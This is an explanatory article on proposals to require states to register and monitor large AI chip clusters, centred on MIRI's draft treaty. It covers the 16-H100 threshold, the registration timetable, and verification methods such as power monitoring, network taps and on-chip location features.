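# Placing AI chips in declared, monitored facilities, including chips held by militaries

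## What the proposals ask for and why they target chips

Chip consolidation is a proposed rule for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). A state that joined would report every large group of AI chips on its territory to an international body, keep those chips at sites known to that body, and let inspectors or instruments check what the chips are doing. The duty would depend on the size of the group, regardless of who owns it. It would cover a cloud company's data center and, in the most detailed draft, a defense ministry's, although foreign inspectors might get less physical access there.

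That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could plausibly wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, with commentary on each article, meant to stop progress toward such systems. Other authors want much less, in one case only a warning before a rival starts a large training run. No government has agreed to any of these proposals.

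### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions in machine learning, many at a time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm NVIDIA. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. A cluster is a group of these chips that can work on one task together, usually because fast cables connect them within one building.

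Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. People easily confuse a total in FLOP with a speed in FLOP per second. The total measures the arithmetic in a whole training run, as kilometers measure the length of a journey.

Chip speed is commonly measured against the NVIDIA H100, a data-center GPU that performs 989 trillion operations per second in half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. That much capacity is one H100-equivalent. To convert other chips, Scher and colleagues multiply the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and a chip with half that score counts as half an H100.

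These units let us estimate how long a forbidden project would take. The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at their full rated speed perform about 10^18 operations per second, so they would reach that limit in a little under twelve days. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take the same chips five weeks. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so the actual times would be longer.

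Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. In the MIRI draft, training includes the first large run and any later process that adjusts the parameters, such as fine-tuning on a specialized set of examples. People could keep running existing models under the draft.

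Monitoring is difficult because the same chips can both train AI models and run them (inference), so a cluster that serves customers during the day could train a new model at night. Scher and colleagues also concede that a limit on training only helps if it takes effect before someone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm when it runs. After that, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

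### Why control the chips

Under present methods, AI systems improve through more computation and better algorithms. Chips are easier to find and monitor than algorithms because they are expensive physical objects that draw a lot of power, whereas a researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training, so they propose limiting the computation used to train it.

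Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, so a rule on clusters of that size would barely affect hobbyists. AI chips are also fairly easy to recognize. They have special circuits for multiplying matrices and a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. But there is no clear boundary between them and other advanced chips, so the MIRI draft applies its limit to a cluster's total capacity.

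Very few companies can make AI chips. NVIDIA designs the great majority of them, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that no rival matches TSMC's scale in the packaging that frontier AI chips require. Monitors at a few plants could therefore track nearly every new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

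China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the NVIDIA chips available to them while they worked on domestic ones, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent is an interested party, and a chip-tracking scheme depends less on the size of the gap than on whether China would let monitors into its own factories.

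Training frontier AI models takes large numbers of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Installations of that size are easy to spot. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller installations quickly become harder to spot. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling plant resembles a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container.

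The computation needed for a given level of ability also shrinks with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 after three years, and the clusters worth watching would become smaller by the same proportion. A single invention can bring a larger reduction, and by an estimate from the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a sevenfold one. The MIRI draft would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, to try to keep the threshold from shifting. It describes the ban as controversial and normally a bad idea, but necessary. The chip rule alone would gain a limited number of years, and fewer if a method emerged that needed little computation.

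### Counting, declaring, monitoring and moving

A satellite can show that a cluster exists without showing what it is for. One cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, according to an article in the defense and strategy magazine War on the Rocks. Discussions of "chip tracking" often conflate demands that require very different degrees of access. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals and found that few called for moving chips.

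| Demand | What it establishes | Matching measure | Proposals that include it, of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many chips exist and who acquired them | Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Declaring | Where the chips are | Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Monitoring | What the chips are computing | On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Moving | That all large groups sit where inspectors can reach them | Consolidation into monitored facilities | 1 |

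A good count of AI chips can still leave most of their locations unknown. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it identified when cataloging buildings held only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch looked only for very large sites, and governments with legal powers could locate more, but sales records list the buyer and not necessarily the building where the chips are kept.

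When a state declares a facility, it reports the site and what is there, and others then have to verify the report. The model is nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews its history. Under some American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties, each side only watched the other's weapons by satellite, while under others each side also reported the number, type and location of its weapons and admitted inspectors to check.

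States declare all their civilian nuclear material, and international inspectors verify the declarations. At first, this system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, though every program that inspectors missed ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon. An AI agreement that only verified declarations would have the same weakness.

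Monitoring means checking the work the chips do. Inspectors might use cameras, power meters, devices that read the traffic between chips, or security features inside the chips. They might also rerun a sample of the jobs that the operator reported. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build several independent methods of this kind, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat. Interviews and whistleblower programs are closer to ready, but their reliability is harder to judge. All of the technical methods require inspectors to know where the chips are, because an owner whose location is unknown could decline to install the monitoring software.

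The most intrusive demand is moving chips, though it is a smaller change than the word "consolidation" suggests. Under the MIRI draft, a large data center would stay in place under the same private owners, and its operator would accept monitoring. Owners of small clusters, down to a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, might have to ship their chips to a larger site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do.

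Scher and colleagues treat gathering chips in monitored facilities as a stopgap until chips can report reliably on their own use. They expect the mechanisms for this to need another two to five years of development, and then more time to reach the chips in use.

### Who wants this, and for what

How strict the rule has to be depends on its aim. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades, until the world knows how to safely build superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. One country cannot achieve the halt alone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next contender would need perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition with worldwide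 reach, led by the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring must cover old chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Some other proposals would track only future production, on the grounds that it will soon far exceed the existing stock.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse, a premise that many specialists do not share. In a 2023 survey that they cite, only 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even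 a 10 percent risk of extinction would be intolerable in any other field.

The article in War on the Rocks describes a more modest bargain. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and any such run would be illegal unless its operator had declared it and accepted monitoring. Neither side would cap what its AI can do. Each would gain protection from surprise and avoid some of the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. The bargain appeals most to governments that doubt a lead would last. A government that expects its lead to become permanent has good reason to refuse, because the warning would help its rival.

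Baker and colleagues ask how states could check compliance with many possible rules, rather than arguing for one. For example, a rule might require developers to test, before widely releasing a powerful model, whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

The proposals differ in their limits on training as well as in their purposes. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set an amount of computation at which training becomes illegal. MIRI's is the lowest at 10^24 FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 existing models had passed by mid-2025. Two others, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, put the ban at 10^27, a thousand times higher. A state could support one of these proposals and consider another unreasonable, even though all of them rely on controlling the same hardware.

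### No agreement as of December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their plan did not exist. By early December 2026 governments were talking more about AI, but none had agreed to register its chips with an international body.

Washington and Beijing had come closest to a shared channel. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials also discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The mechanism was not yet operating in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

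Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the summit, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

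The US administration has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House announced the accord's next deadlines, which are an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines concern the companies' models and their behavior. None of them deals with chips, although Nvidia, the largest chip designer, signed the accord.

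Governments acted that autumn to restrict others' access to chips. On November 15, the US State Department announced a ten-country declaration on AI supply chains, whose signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling. The next day, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Controls of this kind restrict who may buy or use a chip, but they don't require the governments that impose them to report the chips they already hold.

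## Which clusters a size threshold would cover

A duty to declare every large group of AI chips depends on what counts as large and what counts as a group. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more combined computing capacity or more combined memory than 16 H100s. A cluster is therefore covered if it exceeds either 15,824 trillion half-precision operations per second or 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to its processors.

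Chips count toward the same total if any of these is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between the separate machines that hold them add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They work on the same tasks over a network, at any speed.

Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so people with powerful computers at home would not become part of a covered cluster by accident.

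The memory limit is meant to restrict training one model across several small sites. Training over slow links usually involves keeping a full copy of the model at each site and combining the changes only occasionally. The model then has to fit in a single site's memory, so a cap on memory also caps the size of the model. A site at the limit could store about 640 billion parameters at 16 bits each, but fewer in practice because training also needs memory for other things.

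A version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has no memory limit. NVIDIA's H200, which is already on the market, has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit, but an owner could keep 16 undeclared under the website's version.

### Why the limit is 16

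The size threshold follows from the limits on training. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve them. Smaller runs would need no permission. The threshold is meant to ensure that an unmonitored cluster is too slow to reach 10^24 FLOP in any practical amount of time.

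An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the rated speed, which brings the figure back to about 10^15 per chip. A developer could not shrink a run on paper by switching to 8-bit numbers, because each operation would still count in full. Sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so the times are:

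- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

The owner of a cluster just under the size threshold could therefore break the reporting duty in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. To break the ban, the same owner would have to run every chip nonstop for two years.

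The 16-chip limit gives weaker protection against changes to existing models. The draft has a separate, lower ban on post-training, meaning any further training of a finished model, including every model that predates the agreement. That ban starts at 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about ten weeks. Anyone can download many of the models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues say that governments cannot stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications to them. The chip limit would not be enough to do that, so governments would also need whistleblowers, intelligence or some other way to detect the work.

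### Hard cases

A company that bought a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs, would clearly own a covered cluster. The rack would have four and a half times the permitted capacity even if its GPUs were only as fast as H100s, and they are faster. Scher and colleagues also list a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and "every supercomputer", which would include classified ones.

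Data-center GPUs often come in servers of eight. Three such servers with H100s in the same building make 24 chips, which Scher and colleagues name as a covered cluster. The servers would count together even if they belonged to three university laboratories that had never connected them, because being in the same place is enough. The draft does not say how close the servers must be, so it is unclear whether those in neighboring buildings on a campus would count together.

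Two eight-GPU servers contain exactly 16 H100s. The definition covers only clusters above 16, so it leaves out this pair, but a later article describes the permitted groups as those with fewer than 16. Negotiators would have to resolve this inconsistency, since two servers are a natural purchase for a small company.

Gaming cards are harder to classify. The draft's definition of AI chips covers processors designed mainly for AI and may cover hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for it, with the precise list left to an annex. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has roughly two-fifths of an H100's capacity, so 38 of them in one room would exceed the limit. A large gaming café or an animation studio could own that many, while a few old game consoles would fall far below the limit. The commentary on the draft suggests that gaming cards would count if someone could set them up to train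 or run AI.

A distributor's warehouse would presumably count as well, since the draft's definition does not require the chips to be plugged in. The draft even treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Two sites with 15 H100s each are the most revealing case. If a link faster than 25 gigabits per second connects them, or if they train a model together over a slower one, they form a single covered cluster of 30. If neither is true, they are two small groups, and the owner need not declare either. (The definition opens with "any set of AI chips", which would take in the 30 chips regardless. But on that reading all the chips in a country would form one cluster, which cannot be the intention.)

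The owner of 30 chips in one room could avoid the rule by splitting them between two sites, so the draft forbids states to split up clusters for that purpose. It also forbids them to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. An owner who has always had two sites of 15 chips would be within the rules, but one with the same hardware who moved half of a 30-chip cluster last month would not. Inspectors would need purchase and shipping records to tell them apart.

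Splitting also works on a larger scale. The chips for a hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million. Together, the sites could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if the slow links between them caused no slowdown, and in somewhat longer with realistic losses. Working together would make them a covered cluster, but an inspector who visited any one site would find a legal number of chips.

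### Higher thresholds

Other thresholds are much higher because they are meant to prevent different things. Baker and colleagues' verification methods are meant to check large projects that use thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, 16 times the amount at which MIRI's ban begins.

The US government set its own threshold on November 16, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department export rule. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the facility will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

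The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the figure at more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's limit.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of MIRI's limit | 8 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
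| MIRI draft | 16 | 1 week | 2 years |
| US export rule | about 758 | 4 hours | 15 days |
| Baker and colleagues, taking "thousands" as 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

The times assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. A Chinese company that rented slightly fewer chips than the US threshold could exceed the compute limit in MIRI's ban in about two weeks without anyone needing a license. But the export rule is aimed at larger projects. When the MIRI draft appeared, the largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 758 chips about 21 years.

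MIRI's limit applies to the chips at a site, whoever uses them, while the US limit applies to the computing power that a restricted company can use. A data center with 100,000 chips and no restricted customers would therefore not need a license under this part of the US rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. The MIRI draft would count the chips behind a recommender system like any others, since their owner could quickly switch them to training.

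Both rules add up chips at different sites. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US rule counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. This shares a weakness with MIRI's third test, which is whether chips work together, because someone has to know what the chips are doing. The US rule makes suppliers responsible for finding this out. If a data center will not provide information about its customers, the supplier must assume the use is prohibited.

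### Whether 16 is too low

Critics of the MIRI draft have objected that 16 chips are far too few to build a dangerous model. At half speed and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations. No model trained on that scale has caused a catastrophe, so the critics see room for a looser limit. If an unmonitored cluster should need about 50 years to train a model on the scale of today's largest, and better algorithms will cut the computation required tenfold, the limit would be about 64 H100s.

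Part of the disagreement is about how much compute a training run should be allowed to use. Scher and colleagues want to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of what the largest runs use, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. A cluster of 64 chips would reach that limit in six months. A size threshold of 64 chips would therefore only make sense with a higher training limit, which the critics would also have to argue for.

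The other part is about algorithms. The critics allow for a tenfold improvement, but that would take only about two years if the compute needed to train a model of a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year. In less than six years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. Sixteen chips training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, could then do it in two years instead of nearly 1,000 years.

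This calculation may be too pessimistic. Researchers achieved the past rate of progress by experimenting on large clusters, which they would lose under the agreement, and the draft would also ban much of their work. But if progress continued at the old rate, the safe size would shrink quickly. After one year, about five H100s would be equivalent to 16 today, falling to two after two years and 0.6 after three. By the fourth year, a single RTX 5090 would exceed the safe size. Scher and colleagues think governments might be unable to monitor consumer computers, and would be wrong to do so even if they could.

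The choice between 16 and 64 therefore matters less than it might seem. At a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 16 gains about 15 months over a limit of 64. The higher limit might be safe for a long time if the research ban held, but neither would be safe for long if it failed. The stronger argument for 16 is that starting low leaves more time to discover that the ban is failing.

The limit could also change after the agreement took effect. A note on the treaty's web version describes 16 as twice the "clearly-safe" limit in the book and as likely still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight. Under their draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

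### How low the line can go

A threshold of 16 chips is already lower than foreign governments could reliably check from outside. Scher and colleagues judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy to find too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible.

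A threshold set at the size that is easy to detect would achieve very little, however, because clusters that are hard to find could still break the ban within weeks or months. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and 100 could do so in about four months. The threshold therefore has to be well below what satellites can detect, and enforcement between 16 and 1,000 chips would depend mostly on sales records, reporting laws and police powers inside each country.

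Lowering the limit further would require a different kind of enforcement. With a limit of 16, Scher and colleagues ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They decided against registering every chip because they expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the larger clusters. With a limit of two or three, a single workstation could be a covered cluster, and governments would probably have to register individual chips and their buyers. The rule might also cover military units with a few processors in a vehicle, which fall below a limit of 16.

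Governments faced a similar problem in 1963, when they left underground nuclear tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty because those tests were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the threshold for chips gradually. States would first declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then those above 10,000, and so on as inspectors got better at finding smaller ones. But this would give states that wanted to cheat more time to hide their smaller clusters before the rule covered them.

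## How chips would be registered, moved and monitored

Article V of the MIRI draft would require each state to find the covered clusters on its territory, report them and bring them under inspection. The agreement's technical body would supervise this work.

### The register

Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. Each entry would list the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, which help determine whether the chips could train a large model together.

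To keep the register accurate between updates, a state would have to give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body to approve it. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, a state could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. The draft sets no minimum number of chips for this duty, so read literally, it covers the sale of one used GPU. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's rule for small groups of chips, which only requires states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

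Owners could scrap chips only under inspectors' supervision, and the state would file a certificate. Without this rule, an operator could report 500 working H100s as burnt out and take them to a secret site, where they could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in a little over three weeks. A separate article extends the tracking to new chips, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

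States have accepted registers like this for weapons. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their large warships and the tonnage of each. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms, with diagrams of the sites. Unlike those weapons, which governments owned, most large AI data centers belong to private companies.

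### Which chips would move

Scher and colleagues expect data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stay in place if their private operators can install monitoring equipment and keep anyone from carrying chips out. If an operator could not secure the building, the chips would have to go elsewhere.

Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a limited number of secure sites. A university laboratory with 24 H100s would have to ship three servers to a data center and log in from campus. Scher and colleagues compare this to cloud computing and do not consider it very onerous, but the comparison is weaker for an owner who bought chips to keep data off outside networks, as a hospital might. Clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents fall into neither group, and inspectors would presumably decide case by case.

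Governments could make it easier to move chips into monitored facilities by buying small clusters or subsidizing electricity at the new site. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep anyone from repairing them for secret use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

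The draft also limits where the chips can go. For example, it might require that inspectors can reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to use fewer. States would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Many data centers mix the two, so Scher and colleagues would drop this provision if it proved too inconvenient. Some small clusters might have to wait to move until the receiving sites built more space.

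### A timetable that conflicts with the treaty text

Article V gives states 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate all covered clusters. An appendix to the same draft describes the process but allows up to two years for it. The process would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break the training ban soonest.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Monitoring begins by | Time for the largest cluster in the group to reach 10^24 FLOP | Most it could compute before the deadline |
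|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 (taking 100,000 as the largest) | Day 1 | 3 hours | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 days | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 4 months | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest sites to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft or satellites watched for unusual activity. This requires governments to prepare in advance, and Scher and colleagues propose that they monitor clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement begins. Over the next ten days, investigators would examine server sales and interview the technicians who build data centers. Most chips would come under monitoring early because a few large sites hold most of them, even though most clusters are small.

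The last step conflicts with Article V, which requires covered clusters to be in declared facilities by day 120. The appendix has no such deadline for the smallest clusters, so a company with 50 H100s could be on schedule under the appendix and in breach of the treaty on day 121. States could still meet the treaty's deadline for registration, because owners would have to report every covered cluster to their own government by day 100. A state could then submit a complete register on time and check the smallest entries later.

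The slower schedule is less dangerous than its long deadlines suggest. The deadlines grow roughly tenfold each time the clusters shrink tenfold, so no cluster of up to 100,000 chips could perform more than about 9 × 10^24 operations before monitoring began. That is nine times the ban's limit of 10^24, but less than a fiftieth of the largest known training runs when the draft appeared. A strict 120-day deadline would hold a 100-chip cluster to about the limit, but many honest governments would miss it because clusters of that size are hard to find even in their own countries.

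### Checking what the chips are doing

States would accept continuous on-site verification at every declared facility. For ordinary commercial data centers, the draft combines resident inspectors and the operator's declarations with cameras, meters, reruns of declared jobs and, once they exist, monitoring features inside the chips. Military and intelligence sites might rely more on the automated checks.

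Inspectors and cameras could begin monitoring the chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that their main task would be to count the chips and make sure none left the building. The nuclear industry already has similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

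A chip's electricity use can help show whether it is training a model or running one, which cameras cannot show. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a GPU for 23.4 hours, using a coil that senses current in a cable. Kimpson trained a statistical model only on current from when the chip was idle or running inference, and the model then flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the monitor caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

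The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held and each chip in a 10,000-chip data center had its own monitor, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for alarms that lasted or appeared on many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the model learns from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the monitor can accept training as normal and raise no alarm later. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and know what the chips were running at the time.

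A power meter on a whole building is easier to install than one on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) works out how such a meter might reveal undeclared training. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power draw a regular rhythm that inference lacks. The paper models a meter that takes 20 readings a second and has to pick out this rhythm from the building's other power use.

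Inspectors could learn more from network traffic. Baker and colleagues describe taps that copy random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, which inspectors would compare with the programs the operator declared. Tapping the links between servers is practical, but tapping those between a chip and its memory is very difficult. Encryption could make the samples unreadable. Both sides would also have to examine the taps, since the inspected state would worry about spying and the inspectors about tampering.

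Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. It would not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit, because one group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need other evidence.

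Operators' declarations would let inspectors account for each chip's working time. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. Even if inspectors could confirm what the chips did for 99 percent of that time, the remaining 2,400 chip-hours would equal 100 chips working full-time, which could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about four months.

Inspectors would test the declarations by rerunning a random sample of jobs and comparing the results. If 1 percent of the declared jobs were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The jobs may contain trade secrets or private data, so both sides would have to trust the computers used to rerun them, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

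If these methods left too much doubt, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the state would lose the economic benefit of running AI models. Before switching the chips off, a state could give inspectors full access to everything they run, but this would reveal its secrets.

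### Why the chips would be concentrated

Scher and colleagues argue for putting chips in a limited number of places, partly because inspectors need physical access to check what current chips are doing and can cover a few large sites more thoroughly than thousands of small ones.

Placing chips in declared facilities would also make it easier for other states to disable them if the owner's government broke the agreement. The hope is that a government that expected this would see no point in trying. The paper refers to disabling chips, while the treaty commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website refers to destroying them. Either possibility could make a government reluctant to declare its sites. Scher and colleagues chose not to require data centers to be far from cities, partly because they think other states could probably shut one down without much harm to its surroundings.

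Other states would have to act quickly if a government expelled the inspectors, because a site with 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months. If states scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips intact makes the breakout time short, but they decided against scrapping them because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they expect monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement to be enough.

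### Monitoring features inside chips

Concentrating chips would matter less if they could reliably report where they are and what they are doing. A chip can prove its location by holding a secret digital key and using it to answer messages from servers in known places. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device in the right place could then answer for the chip. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

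A chip's location alone does not show whether it is being used to train a forbidden model. One proposal is to attach a secure processor to the chip that can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A casing would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

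Other estimates are longer. Scher and colleagues estimate two to five years of development, a figure they take from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That figure is for features that could withstand a capable state that might cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Weaker features might be ready within months. Replacing existing chips with new ones that have the stronger features might take another four years. Scher and colleagues think governments could instead retrofit existing chips in one or two years, provided they were already tracking them. They start their estimate in late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress by then. A full system would then be ready between 2028 and 2032 with retrofitting, or between 2031 and 2034 with replacement.

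The more recent *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds a similar gap. Most of the ready ones help with ordinary monitoring or administration. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters that count a chip's computation and built-in off-switches, are still in research and development.

On-chip features would reduce the need to move chips, but governments would still need a register to know which chips to retrofit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a register, then tracking changes of custody with random audits, and only then adding on-chip features. This would avoid the disruption of moving chips into declared facilities, but states would have to rely on audits for years, and a state that distrusted the others would have little reason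 to accept that.

### Location tracking in US law

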